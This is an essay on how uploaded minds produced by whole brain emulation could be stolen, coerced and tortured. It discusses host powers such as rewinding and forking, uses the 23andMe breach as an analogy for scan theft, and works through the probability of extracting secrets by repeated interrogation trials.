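# The Vulnerability of Uploaded Minds to Coercion, Theft and Torture

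## What an uploaded mind is and why existing as data exposes it

An uploaded mind is a person's mind running as a computer program. The usual proposal for making one is whole brain emulation, which means scanning a particular brain in fine detail and then running a software model that keeps the causal structure that produces that person's thoughts and behaviour. Nobody has uploaded a human being, and even an optimistic estimate puts the first human emulation in the late 2040s. People have already written about the dangers because such a mind would consist of files, and anyone who controlled the computer could do things to it that are impossible with a body.

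*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), the Oxford roadmap that set the field's terms, distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation also reproduces the internal dynamics that cause them. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can write in the diarist's voice, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably invent one. An emulation would retrieve the actual memory, or report that it had none. This makes an emulation much more useful to an interrogator, because it holds what the person knows, including what they never wrote down.

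### From brain to program

The methods that can now scan a brain at the necessary resolution don't work on a living one. Technicians preserve the brain's structure with chemicals, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, and image each section finely enough to show individual synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to one another. Software then aligns the images and traces every neuron through the stack, while people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which.

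A wiring diagram can't run by itself, so modellers give each neuron and synapse an equation for how it responds to input. They set the numbers in those equations, ideally from recordings of activity made while the same brain was alive. Then they run the program and connect it to a body and surroundings, simulated or robotic, so that it can sense and move.

In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) calls this route destructive uploading and describes two others. In gradual uploading, tiny devices replace neurons one at a time. In nondestructive uploading, a scanner reads the living brain and leaves it intact, so the uploaded mind and the biological original would both exist. Chalmers saw no technology on the horizon that could do this.

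All of these routes assume that there is a level of detail between the atom and the whole brain at which a model can ignore everything smaller and still behave correctly. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation. Most participants at the 2007 workshop behind their roadmap placed that level between the firing of individual neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside them. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible if no such level exists.

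### Where the work stands

The companion site to the report *State of Brain Emulation 2025* gives neuron counts and mapping progress for five animals. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026), by the report's project lead, adds rough estimates of the cost and date of a first convincing emulation.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map so far | Schons's estimate for an emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
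| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | complete, from about ten individuals | none given |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | whole brain imaged, proofreading under way | about $100 million, in three to eight years |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | complete | about $100 million, in three to eight years |
| Mouse | about 70 million | one cubic millimetre of visual cortex | about $1 billion, in the 2030s |
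| Human | about 86 billion | one cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain | tens of billions of dollars, by the late 2040s |

Schons says that for the larger animals, costs could be ten times higher and the dates could slip by ten years for the mouse and by 20 to 50 for the human. His human cost estimate also assumes that methods keep getting cheaper. When he extrapolates directly from near-term costs, the first human wiring map alone comes to around $100 billion. Mapping costs have fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm in the 1980s to about $100 for small animals today. But a billion-dollar human map would require a cost of one cent per neuron, and proofreading alone still costs about $1,000 per neuron for rodents. In May 2026, the Allen Institute, a Seattle research organisation whose scientist Anton Arkhipov co-wrote the report, repeated the three-to-eight-year estimate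 for fly and fish and called a human emulation "likely a few decades away".

Mapping a brain's wiring is easier than recording its activity. No one has yet recorded every neuron of any animal's brain in action, and the best recordings of the worm capture about half of its 300 neurons, for minutes at a time, with the worm held still. This is why the worm's wiring map, finished in 1986, has not yet led to a complete simulation of the worm. Raw computing power is less of an obstacle. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors, at 1/120 of natural speed. However, they had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show a single cell, and they gave each neuron only a tenth to a fifth of its real number of synapses.

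In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, credited the virtual animal with 91% "behavior accuracy" without explaining what the percentage measured. Two days later the company published a more cautious technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The brain model treats each of about 140,000 neurons as a simple unit that adds up incoming signals, leaks charge and fires at a threshold. Virtual sugar or dust activates sensory neurons, the activity spreads through roughly 50 million connections, and a few output neurons steer a simulated body with 87 joints. Brain and body exchange data every 15 milliseconds. The virtual fly walked to food, stopped to groom, and ate.

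The walking in Eon Systems' fly demonstration came from controllers already trained to imitate real flies, and the brain model supplied little more than instructions to turn or go forward. Eon's engineers chose by hand how strongly each output neuron should affect movement, and they used only a handful of these neurons, while a fly has over a thousand. The vision model ran but barely affected behaviour. The embodied fly did not flee from looming shapes, had almost nothing corresponding to hunger or hormones, and could not form long-term memories. Eon itself warns against taking the demonstration as proof that structure alone is enough to recover a fly's behaviour.

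Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) then showed in *The digital sphinx* how little a convincing walk proves. They took the wiring diagram of the worm, which has no legs, fed it signals from a simulated fly body through random connections, and trained a separate network to turn the worm's motor-neuron activity into leg movements. The result walked like a fly. All the learning had taken place in the separate network, and a randomly wired "brain" would have worked equally well. In The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering and a co-author of the 2025 report, conceded that the company's model was not a full copy of a fly and that "digital twin" might be a better name. The same caution will apply to people, because conversation alone will not reveal whether a program that talks like someone's late husband is an emulation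 of him or only mimics him.

Schons expects the first human emulations to also differ from an uploaded person, because they will be assembled from many individuals' data and have no particular person's memories. Such a generic emulation might still be able to suffer, but it would have no individual's secrets to steal.

### What a host can do to a running mind

Andregg ended the fly announcement with a pitch for human uploading, saying the uploaded person would be free from illness, "editable", and able to run faster than real time. He did not say who would do the editing. The host, meaning whoever controls the computer that runs an instance (one running copy of an uploaded mind), is best placed to do it.

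| Operation | What the host does | Nearest bodily equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | Duplicates the data, while the original runs on and notices nothing | None |
| Pause | Halts the program, for a second or a century | General anaesthesia, except that the body goes on ageing |
| Rewind | Restores an earlier saved state, so that the instance remembers nothing since | Amnesia from drugs or injury, which never returns the whole brain to an earlier condition |
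| Fork | Starts two or more instances from the same saved state | None; identical twins share genes but not memories |
| Speed up | Runs more brain time per second of outside time | None |
| Edit | Changes the stored values behind a memory, mood or desire | Psychiatric drugs, brain surgery and indoctrination, all much cruder |
| Control inputs | Supplies everything the instance sees, hears and feels | Solitary confinement, though a prisoner keeps his own body |
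| Delete | Erases the saved state and every backup | Killing; if a backup survives, none |

In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg observed that a host could start an emulation several times, stop it, delete it or restore it from a backup, and that this "confuses many ethical systems". People who run servers do most of these things to ordinary programs every day. Death normally ends a person for good, but an emulation could suffer a partial death, losing only the memories formed since its last backup.

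Some of the clearest accounts of these powers come from writers interested in output rather than abuse. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) suggested regularly saving each emulation's state to identify when it was most productive. In passages that Hanson quotes in *Shulman On Superorgs*, he also proposed testing copies' loyalty with staged situations and direct inspection of their software, and replacing each copy after a short period of work with a fresh one from the same saved state. Shulman imagined emulations that consent to all this, but the techniques would work just as well on emulations that don't.

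Some of these operations require more knowledge than others. A host could copy, pause, rewind or fork a mind on the first day without understanding anything inside it, treating it as a sealed file. This is possible because emulation, as Sandberg and Bostrom describe it, reproduces the parts of a brain without understanding the whole. Removing one memory or installing one loyalty would require the understanding that this approach skips. The economist Robin Hanson makes a similar assumption in *The Age of Em* (2016), where "ems", his word for emulated people, tolerate only a limited set of tweaks. Crude edits would come sooner. Drugs already change mood without rewiring the brain, and a host whose model included the relevant chemistry could presumably produce the same effects.

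Speedup is the ratio of time experienced by an instance to time passing outside. Hanson estimates that the cost of hardware rises roughly in proportion to speed. An instance running at 1,000 times human speed would live through about two years and nine months in one outside day, and that day would cost about as much as running it at normal speed for the whole period. A host could therefore put an instance through a decade of suffering in less than a week for little more than it would cost at normal speed. Doing this to many copies is one route to what philosophers call an s-risk, a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond anything that has existed so far. Early emulations may run slower than life, however, as the Fudan simulation did at a speedup of 1/120.

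### Thief, host and state

An outside thief can at first perform only one of these operations, copying. He may copy a running instance or a scan, the stored data from which an uploaded mind can be started. If he loads the copy onto his own machine, he becomes its host and can perform the other operations in the table, while the original carries on elsewhere with no reason to suspect anything. How likely this is depends on ordinary computer security. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, argue that open development makes the technology safer if the computers that run emulations can be made secure, but may make it more dangerous if their insecurity is deep and unavoidable.

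The host, which might be an employer, a cloud company, a hospital, or a relative who inherited the server, doesn't need to break in. Locks on a data centre don't keep out the people who own it, and a program normally has to be readable to the machine that runs it.

A state with legal power over the host can order it to copy an uploaded mind or switch off an instance, forbid it to mention an order to copy, and punish it for refusing. An honest host with excellent security protects the mind from thieves and from misuse by the host itself, but not from a valid court order. The state is also the most likely source of any law restraining thieves and hosts, so it is risky both to trust it and to do without it.

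### Whether anyone is there to be harmed

A program can be treated cruelly only if it can feel what is done to it. The moral stakes therefore depend on the assumption that an emulation can be conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be one. No experiment has tested this assumption.

Chalmers defends the assumption from a functionalist position, on which consciousness depends on a system's causal organisation and not on what the system is made of. He imagines replacing a brain's neurons one by one with artificial parts that respond to every input exactly as the originals did. The person's behaviour never changes, and he keeps saying that all is well. His consciousness could vanish suddenly, fade gradually or stay. If it vanished at a single replacement, all of it would have depended on one neuron, or on a fraction of one if that neuron were replaced piece by piece. If it faded,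 the person would sincerely report full consciousness when he had only part of it, so he would be badly wrong about his own experience while reasoning as well as ever. Chalmers thinks the third possibility is by far the most plausible. Since the last replacement leaves a fully artificial system, he concludes that a good enough upload would be conscious too. He assumes that artificial parts can match the originals perfectly, and he admits that no "consciousness meter" exists to check the answer.

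The best-developed objection comes from Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, and one of its two parts concerns chemistry. A connectome leaves out serotonin, dopamine and the many other substances that alter how neurons behave, sometimes silencing whole circuits. Drugs can bring on sleep, excitement or hallucinations, probably without changing any connections, so a copy of the wiring is not a copy of the mind. This is a serious problem for anyone hoping to upload people cheaply and soon, but it doesn't refute Chalmers, because he stipulates a duplicate of every part that matters, including parts smaller than a neuron. If the chemistry matters because of what it does, uploading will need a more detailed scan and come later, but an uploaded person can still be hurt.

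The biological theory of consciousness, which Mandelbaum takes mainly from the philosopher Ned Block, holds that experience depends on the specific machinery of living neurons. If so, no program could be conscious, however faithfully it copied a brain. Block argues partly from an old experiment in which viewers glimpse twelve letters in three rows of four. If a cue afterwards picks out any one row, they can name three or four of its letters. Without a cue, they can name only three or four in all. Block infers that they consciously saw all twelve but had access to only a few, and so that a leading functionalist theory is wrong to equate being conscious with being available for report. Other philosophers dispute his reading of the experiment, and Mandelbaum claims only that the biological theory is one of very few live options, not that it is true. That seems right, and it means that anyone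 weighing these dangers has to multiply them by the probability, well short of one, that uploads can feel anything. That uncertainty is also a poor excuse for a host to mistreat an upload, since the upload would suffer if the host were wrong.

Some dangers exist whether or not an emulation can feel anything. Sandberg and Bostrom hold that an emulation could fill a person's social role well enough to convince people who know him, and that this requires no strong assumption about the nature of mind. If an emulation felt nothing but held a living person's memories, a thief could still question it about bank passwords, and the living person would bear the loss. Mandelbaum has doubts about this, because wanting something may require feeling, and a program that wants nothing might not answer.

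Chalmers has no settled view on whether an uploaded mind is the same person as the original, and he would hesitate before undergoing destructive uploading. The question hardly matters for the victim of an abusive host, because a conscious copy would suffer as much either way.

### How vulnerable, and to whom

The standard vocabulary for this kind of exposure comes from a paper on economic exploitation, *Exploitation, Vulnerability, and Social Domination* (Vrousalis 2013), which describes people stuck in a deep pit with mudslides. They are vulnerable in an absolute sense because they run a substantial risk of a serious loss, whether or not anyone else is involved. If someone stands above them with a rope, their vulnerability becomes relational, because their safety depends on that person's willingness to throw it. Vrousalis gives three conditions that are together sufficient for B to be relationally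 vulnerable to A: B lacks something B needs to flourish, B can get it only from A, and A is free to withhold it.

Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, applies the three conditions to emulated minds. He treats them as a full definition of vulnerability, which is stronger than what Vrousalis wrote, and then makes vulnerability a matter of degree. B is extremely vulnerable when all three are fully met, and less vulnerable as more independent suppliers appear, as the thing supplied becomes less essential, and as rules narrow A's freedom to refuse. An uploaded mind on a single host's server is highly vulnerable by all three measures, because it needs processor time to exist, only one party supplies that time, and no law yet obliges that party to continue.

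Chomanski takes his description of an emulation's vulnerability from Sandberg, who wrote in a 2014 paper that anyone with access to the system can erase or change an emulation's software and mental states, that its survival depends on hardware it may not control, and that it is open to "undetectable violations such as illicit copying". Chomanski also quotes Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, who go further and credit whoever runs a simulated world with "godlike powers" over its inhabitants, including the power to change the past by returning to a save point. For Chomanski, the closest human comparison is a very small child, except that the emulation would have an adult's mind and might never outgrow its dependence.

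Adults put their lives in other people's hands when they fly, but they choose to board the plane. Chomanski argues that an emulation cannot agree to its own creation. This is clearly true of a stolen copy, but less clearly true of someone who signs up for uploading and, if Chalmers's more optimistic view of identity is right, wakes as the same person. Chomanski concludes that whether making such minds is permissible depends less on their vulnerability than on whether institutions can stop people from exploiting it.

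His scale fits the host better than the thief. A thief withholds nothing the victim needs, and until the theft succeeds, the victim's situation is closer to the mudslide, a risk of loss that no particular person controls. Reducing one exposure can also increase the other. An uploaded mind that keeps copies with five independent hosts depends far less on any one of them, but thieves then have five places where they could steal a copy.

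## Theft of a stored scan or a running mind

Mind theft means taking or running a copy of an uploaded mind or stored scan without the consent of the person it came from. Nobody has committed it, because no such minds or scans exist yet, but most of the steps would resemble thefts of other data. Suppose a woman arranges for a clinic to preserve and scan her brain after her death, and a hosting company then runs the scan, so that she wakes as an uploaded mind. A thief could look for a copy of her in several places.

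The clinic has the first copy of the scan and the microscope images used to make it. It has to show those images to the people who correct the software's tracing mistakes. An archive keeps a second copy in case the clinic loses the first, and that copy may sit unchecked for decades on machines with aging software. The scan is probably safest while it crosses the network to the host, since companies now routinely encrypt data in transit. The host then makes backups, perhaps a great many. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson estimates that emulated people could afford to save an archive copy at least every five minutes of experienced time. Each backup protects the uploaded person against deletion but is also another file that a thief could steal.

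The running instance sits in the host's memory, normally in readable form. Peter Eckersley, then chief computer scientist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, described the same weakness in ordinary cloud services. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015* (2015) records his view that engineers could build computers that keep data encrypted at every level, but that nobody does in practice because such systems are less convenient to work with. A live instance is still difficult to steal because it changes while the thief is copying it. A copy made piece by piece over several days would mix states from different moments and probably wouldn't run. A thief would do better to take a recent backup, which doesn't change during copying.

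### Getting in without being noticed

A thief may not have to break any encryption to steal a stored scan. In April 2023 a hacker began trying usernames and passwords stolen from other websites on the login page of 23andMe, a DNA-testing company that holds irreplaceable biological data. This method, called credential stuffing, works because people reuse passwords. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Summary of joint investigation into data breach at 23andMe*, the hacker got into more than 18,000 accounts over five months. Fewer than 22% of customers had turned on stronger login protection, which 23andMe had left optional to avoid "friction in the user experience". Once inside an account, the hacker could download the customer's raw DNA data without any further check.

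Those 18,000 accounts exposed almost 7 million people, because many customers had switched on a feature that shared some of their details with genetic relatives. A stolen scan would also expose people who never agreed to a scan. The woman's scan would expose her sister's affair and her husband's debts, because she remembers both.

23andMe had plenty of warning of its 2023 data breach. In July the hacker's program logged in to a single account more than a million times in one day and knocked the site offline. Later that month the hacker tried to transfer profiles in 400 accounts, and the company investigated without realising that this was part of a larger attack. In August someone told customer service that a thief had data on more than ten million users, and 23andMe dismissed the message as a hoax. It confirmed the breach only in October, after the hacker had advertised the data on Reddit.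 The customers whose accounts the hacker had opened did not learn of it until January 2024.

The hacker gave himself away by trying to sell what he had stolen. A thief who wants to run the copied mind himself has no reason to advertise it. The woman's own instance does not feel the copying, and the only evidence is in the host's logs, which she may have no right to read. If the thief works for the host, he may be able to alter them. She would at least learn from a ransom demand that a copy exists.

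### How far size protects a scan

A scan of a mind would be far larger than a consumer DNA file, which downloads in moments, and the time needed to copy it gives it some protection. Sending a one-petabyte scan (8 × 10^15 bits) over a link of 10 gigabits per second would take 8 × 10^5 seconds, or a little over nine days, if the thief could use the whole link.

One petabyte may be too low. In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a model of spiking neurons would need about ten petabytes of memory, and that one that also tracks the brain's metabolism would need about an exabyte (a thousand petabytes).

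| Size of the stolen data | At 10 gigabits per second | At 100 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 petabyte | 9 days | 22 hours |
| 10 petabytes (spiking neurons) | 3 months | 9 days |
| 1 exabyte (metabolism as well) | 25 years | 2.5 years |

Nine days is too long for a contractor who is alone with the machine for an afternoon, or for an intruder whose login the host cancels the next morning. It also gives a host that monitors its outgoing traffic time to notice the copying. But a thief who had five months, as the 23andMe hacker did, could copy sixteen such scans at full speed, or copy just one using about 6% of the link and hope that it passed for routine backup traffic. Size does even less to stop someone who works in the building, because a petabyte fits on a few dozen large hard disks, which he can carry out.

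The protection also shrinks as networks improve. A host could restore some of it by putting the archive behind a slow connection. At 100 megabits per second, transferring a petabyte takes two and a half years. But the slow connection would also keep the woman from leaving quickly if the host went bankrupt or turned on her.

### Running the stolen copy

A thief who has the file still needs emulation software, a simulated body and surroundings, and a very large computer before they can hurt anyone. Even the Fudan team's crude simulation needed thousands of graphics processors and ran far slower than real time. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that running a model of spiking neurons in real time would take about 10^18 operations per second, roughly what today's largest supercomputers can do. They estimated that modelling each neuron's detailed electrical behaviour would take ten thousand times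 more.

Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes whole brain emulation, argues that anyone trying to use emulations for mass destruction would "light up like a beacon on the map" through their power consumption and purchases of hardware. A mind thief would also find it hard to hide in the early years, but he could run the copy slowly, run it just long enough to ask it a few questions, or sell it to a government that already owns the data centres. He could also wait, since a stolen scan doesn't spoil and a computer that only a state can afford today may be cheap in thirty years. Carboncopies also expects early emulation work to be open source, in which case the thief wouldn't have to write the software himself.

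### Why the loss is permanent

A stolen password is useful only for the access it gives, so it becomes useless once its owner changes it. 23andMe took four days to log everyone out and force new passwords, and about a month to disable DNA downloads. These steps locked the hacker out of the accounts but didn't recover the data he had already taken, and customers can't change their DNA.

A scan goes out of date in a way that DNA doesn't, because people change. But a woman whose scan is stolen can change her bank passwords, not her past or her fears, and the copy knows both. If uploaded minds can feel, the copy is also someone who needs rescuing, and protecting the original woman doesn't help the copy. A thief who is caught and hands over the file may have left another copy somewhere else.

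In 2002, the computer engineer Wei Dai asked on a mailing list whether he should consider uploading only if he could accept that all the bits in his mind would leak, and what would happen if someone across the world took control of his upload and started changing his values. Crocker (2002), in *Re: impossibility of computer security?*, replied that leaks are harder to prevent than hostile control, because a system can make control depend on being in a certain place or holding a certain physical object. This is sound advice for protecting the woman's original instance, but it doesn't help the copy. Anyone who has her bits and a suitable computer has full control of the copy that wakes up on it, so a leak of an uploaded mind leads to the hostile control that Dai feared more.

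The 23andMe data breach suggests how little a legal system may offer after a theft. In July 2026 a US bankruptcy judge approved a $46.75 million settlement for the victims, as reported in Claims Journal's *Judge Approves $46.75 Million Payout for 23andMe Data Breach Victims* (2026). Split equally, that would give each person exposed less than $7. Britain fined the company £2.31 million, but Canada had no power to impose a similar penalty, as CP24 (2025) reported. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures $6 Million Settlement in 23andMe Litigation* (2026) announced a further settlement, which was still awaiting court approval in October 2026.

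Smalley (2026), in *23andMe successor settles with California for $6 million over cybersecurity failings*, reports that by then the bankrupt company had sold its customers' saliva samples and genetic data to a nonprofit created by Anne Wojcicki, the company's founder. Customers kept the right to have their data deleted and their samples destroyed. An uploaded mind could be sold in the same way, without any theft, and if she had the same right to deletion, using it would mean ending her own life.

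### Minds that fear copying and minds that allow it

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson, an economist, describes a society of emulated people, or "ems". Most of them fear theft because it could lead to torture, slavery, exposed secrets or lost investments. Investments are at risk because training one worker and then making many copies is much cheaper than training each worker separately, so a thief who takes a single trained em gets the training for nothing and can sell the same labour. Hanson thinks slavery would be possible but not very profitable, because free ems already work for little more than the cost of their hardware.

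He expects mind theft to inspire "great moral outrage" and charitable efforts, and he is fairly relaxed about preventing it, saying that many strategies are available. Several habits he describes would help. His ems can usually verify the identity of the people they deal with, they want reliable records of when and where they have been copied, and some can veto new copies of themselves. These habits work best against people who copy through the proper channels. A thief who copies a backup directly from the disk doesn't ask permission or add to the record, and the theft can't cause outrage unless somebody discovers it.

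Some of Hanson's ems instead let anyone copy and run them. He imagines "open-source" lovers who would give every em a decent minimum standard of romantic partner. Crocker had given similar general advice, to assume that bits will always escape and to arrange life so that little harm follows. Nobody can steal an em who lets everyone copy her, and she has no investment to lose and presumably few secrets. But her permission came from one instance on one day. Her copies may end up with hosts she would never have chosen, and allowing free copying does not make torture any less bad for them.

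### Whether attackers or defenders win

Eckersley and Sandberg considered a larger danger than the theft of one person. They asked whether brain emulation could be catastrophic for the world, and concluded that the answer depends heavily on the balance between attackers and defenders in computer security. Emulation is comparatively safe if owners of processor time can keep control of it, but more likely to destabilise relations between states if processor time is easy to steal. Anyone who could steal both a skilled mind and the computers to run it on would have a workforce that cost almost nothing. Eckersley said in the Open Philanthropy conversation that groups of emulations with reason to fear one another might attack first, and that such attacks could escalate unpredictably.

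Eckersley and Sandberg argue that the case for openness also depends on how secure computers are. When computers are secure, publishing the emulation software does little to help a thief, who still can't get a scan. Publication also lets outsiders inspect the code for back doors and prevents any single company or army from having the technology to itself. When computers are deeply insecure, scans will leak whatever anyone does, and published software weakens one of the few obstacles left, the difficulty of running them. Eckersley and Sandberg thought there was some reason to believe that computers can be secured, so they tentatively favoured open development. They also thought it safer for emulation to arrive early, while processors are slow enough for its effects to be gradual.

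One of their scenarios is titled "The Attacker Always Wins". In *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, a discussion on the forum of the science-fiction project Orion's Arm, a reader pointed out that things might be worse if capable AI came before emulation, because it could probably hack an uploaded person fairly easily. Capable AI has come first, and its effect on security so far is mixed.

Joshua Saxe, who led AI security work at Meta, discussed in a 2026 interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk why AI has so far favoured defenders, partly by letting them fix bugs in bulk. A fix protects only the machines on which someone installs it, so bulk fixing doesn't help an archive that nobody maintains. Saxe also discussed how states will turn openly published AI models into cyber weapons, a worry about openness much like Eckersley and Sandberg's. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*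 (2025) lists 44 expected effects of AI on cyber conflict and concludes that there is no single answer about which side gains. That seems more accurate than either of Eckersley and Sandberg's two cases. The 23andMe hacker succeeded without any advance in hacking, against a company that hadn't taken ordinary precautions.

Stopping most thefts is also not enough to protect an uploaded mind. A bank that suffers one theft a century is doing well, but a single theft of a scan is permanent for the person in it. Suppose an archive has a 1% chance of a successful theft each year, independent of other years. The chance of at least one theft over a century is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. With five such archives whose risks are independent, it is over 99%.

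### The nearest devices in use

Brain-computer interfaces, implants that record from the brain and sometimes stimulate it, are the closest existing test of how well manufacturers protect neural data. Schroder, Sirbu and colleagues modelled the threats to a typical patient with a wireless implant in *Cyber Risks to Next-Gen Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2025). They judged remote attack much more likely than physical attack because the device is inside the skull. They also cite a survey of seven leading devices, including ones from Medtronic and Neuralink, none of which encrypted its data. The usual reason was the tiny amount of power an implant can safely use, although a research chip called HALO encrypted its data within that limit. Many older medical devices don't check whether whoever connects to them has permission.

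The survey dates from 2020, so it is weak evidence about the newest implants, but it shows manufacturers putting function ahead of security, much as 23andMe did with its logins. Schroder and colleagues warn that a breach of a widely used implant could let attackers harvest thoughts and memories across a population. Nothing in the survey supports that yet. The Neuralink device recorded through 3,072 channels and most of the others through fewer than 50, so a thief would get a small sample of brain activity, far less than a scan. Such recordings could become more valuable later, since modellers would like activity data from the same brain when they tune an emulation.

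Securing one part of such a system is not enough. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026), a survey of security in neurotechnology, describes how attacks combine. A supplier's tampered component can open a hidden channel for later use, and a stolen login can help an attacker forge the check meant to detect tampered software. The woman's scan would pass through several organisations, each with its own suppliers and logins, so a thief could start with the weakest.

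Schroder and colleagues recommend that regulators require encryption for data leaving the brain but leave it optional for data stored on an implant with no physical ports, because bone and skin already keep thieves away and encryption uses power. This advice would be dangerous if hosts applied it to stored scans, which lack that physical protection and may sit in the same archive for a century.

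## Interrogation by rewinding, forking and repeated trials

Suppose a captor has stolen a copy of an uploaded journalist. He wants the passphrase to her encrypted notes and the name of the official who leaked documents to her. Nobody has carried out such an interrogation, so the nearest evidence comes from research on questioning living people.

A living prisoner learns during an interrogation. After a week she knows which officer only pretends to be kind, how much her captors have found out, and which of their threats are bluffs. Her captors learn about her too, but their mistakes weaken their position because she remembers them. Rewinding an uploaded prisoner erases what she has learned. The captor restores the state he saved before the first question, and she has no memory of the officer who pretends to be kind, while he has a transcript of everything she said to him. If she let slip in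 the ninth session that she worries about her brother, he can open the tenth by mentioning the brother.

Forking lets an interrogator compare approaches. He can start twenty instances from the same state, threaten ten and befriend the other ten. All begin as the same person in the same mood, so if one group talks much more than the other, the approach is the likely reason.

The captor can also choose which state to save. *Mechanisms of Self-Regulatory Decline in Accusatorial Interrogations* proposes that accusatory questioning uses up a limited supply of self-control until the suspect acts on impulse. Rewinding to the start would restore the journalist's self-control. If the captor prefers her exhausted, he could question her for 16 hours, save that state and begin every later trial from it. Her answers would probably be less accurate. According to *How sleep and fatigue shape statements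 in evidence*, Leo and Drizin found that lengthy interrogations, averaging 16 hours, preceded the vast majority of proven false confessions. Preliminary experiments also suggest that sleep-deprived people are about five times more likely to sign a false confession.

### Faked surroundings and faked friends

The captor may not need to ask for the passphrase. Because he hosts the copy, he can start the copy in a replica of the journalist's virtual flat on what seems to be an ordinary morning. The copy doesn't remember being captured, because the thief copied the journalist without her noticing. She sits down at what looks like her own computer and types the passphrase. If a mistake in the replica makes her suspicious, the captor corrects it and rewinds her to try again.

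Getting the name takes more work. The captor might fake a call from her editor asking whether the source is safe, but someone has to play the editor. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects intelligent artificial characters to be too expensive for most virtual worlds, but he also assumes that artificial intelligence will be less than halfway to human abilities when emulations arrive. That assumption now looks wrong, and a conversational program that had read the editor's messages might be convincing enough. If it weren't, the captor could improve the program, rewind her again and retry the call.

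Most people find it hard to stay silent even when they know who is asking. A New Statesman article on the Irish neuroscientist Shane O'Mara cites a 1993 finding that over 95% of people in police custody will answer questions if given the space to do so. This doesn't mean that 95% would name a source, which is a much bigger step than answering some questions. But a journalist who thinks she is talking to her editor isn't trying to keep the source's name from him.

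Hanson's emulated people have a partial defence. They agree to spend some of their time in simulations that they can't tell from reality, so they suspect a simulation whenever something unusual happens and are especially loyal and reliable at those moments. This habit might protect the journalist from a dramatic fake, such as a sudden rescue by friends, but it would be less useful against a simulation of an ordinary morning at home. Hardware that blocks rewinding would help more, since the captor would have to make the simulated flat convincing on the first attempt.

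### The arithmetic of repeated trials

If each trial has a probability p of getting the secret, and the trials are independent, the chance that at least one of n trials succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 1% and n = 500, this is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99.3%. The captor has an even chance after 69 trials. A person who would hold out 99 times in 100 is very good at keeping secrets, and living prisoners rarely have to be better. If each trial takes an hour and the captor has enough computers, he can run all 500 at once and finish within the hour.

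However, trials from one saved state are not independent, because every instance starts with the same loyalties and the same reasons for refusing. If the emulation contains no randomness and the captor repeats exactly the same inputs, he will get the same answer 500 times and learn nothing after the first trial. He has to vary the script, the setting or the random noise in the emulation, and small variations may make no difference to someone who has firmly made up her mind.

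The 1% may also be an average over very different people. Suppose that 30% of people would never disclose the secret under any approach the captor has, and that the other 70% each have a 1/70 chance (about 1.4%) of disclosing it per trial. The average is still 1%. Even if each person's trials are independent, the captor's chance of success with a randomly chosen person after n trials is 0.7 × [1 − (1 − 1/70)^n], which never exceeds 70%.

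| Trials | Success if everyone has a 1% chance per trial | Success if 30% never disclose | Chance that someone who has not yet disclosed never will |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 30% |
| 100 | 63% | 53% | 64% |
| 200 | 87% | 66% | 88% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 69.9% | 99.8% |

The last column applies to the mixed population. After 200 failures, the captor should think it 88% likely that further attempts on this prisoner would be useless. The 30% is only an illustration, since nobody knows the real share, but for any given average p, differences between people always lower the success rate of repeated trials.

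The simple formula can also give too low a figure, because it ignores what the captor learns. If the chances of success on successive trials are p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). Suppose p starts at 1% and rises by a tenth of a percentage point with each trial. The captor then has about an 83% chance of succeeding within 50 trials, compared with 39% if he learned nothing. A new approach might also work on some people who had resisted all the old ones. Rewinding therefore makes a captor much more dangerous, but the 99.3% figure is not a forecast for any particular prisoner.

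### Which answers a captor can check

An answer is useful to the captor only if he can tell whether it is true. He can quickly test a passphrase on the encrypted notes, so even hundreds of wrong answers barely slow him down, although he could be fooled if the journalist has set up a second passphrase that opens a harmless decoy. The name of her source is much harder to test.

Suppose that in each trial she has a 1% chance of giving the true name and a 5% chance of giving a false one to make the questioning stop. Over 500 trials, the captor can expect about five true answers and 25 false ones. If the false answers all name different people, the true name stands out because it comes up about five times. But if his questions reveal whom he already suspects, most of the false answers may name that suspect, and the most common answer will be wrong.

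Copies can agree and still be wrong. If the official gave the journalist a false name, all 500 instances will sincerely repeat it. They will also share any cover story she prepared before her state was saved. Agreement among 500 people who had each met the official separately would be strong evidence, but the copies count as only one witness because they share the same memories of him. Disagreement between copies is more informative, because a detail that changes from one instance to the next was probably made up on the spot.

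Interrogators can't reliably tell true confessions from false ones by listening, either. *Interview and interrogation methods and their effects on true and false confessions* (Catlin, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Kassin and colleagues in which prisoners recorded one confession to the crime they had committed and another to an invented crime. Police officers and students both did badly at telling which was which, and the officers were no better than the students, although they were more confident.

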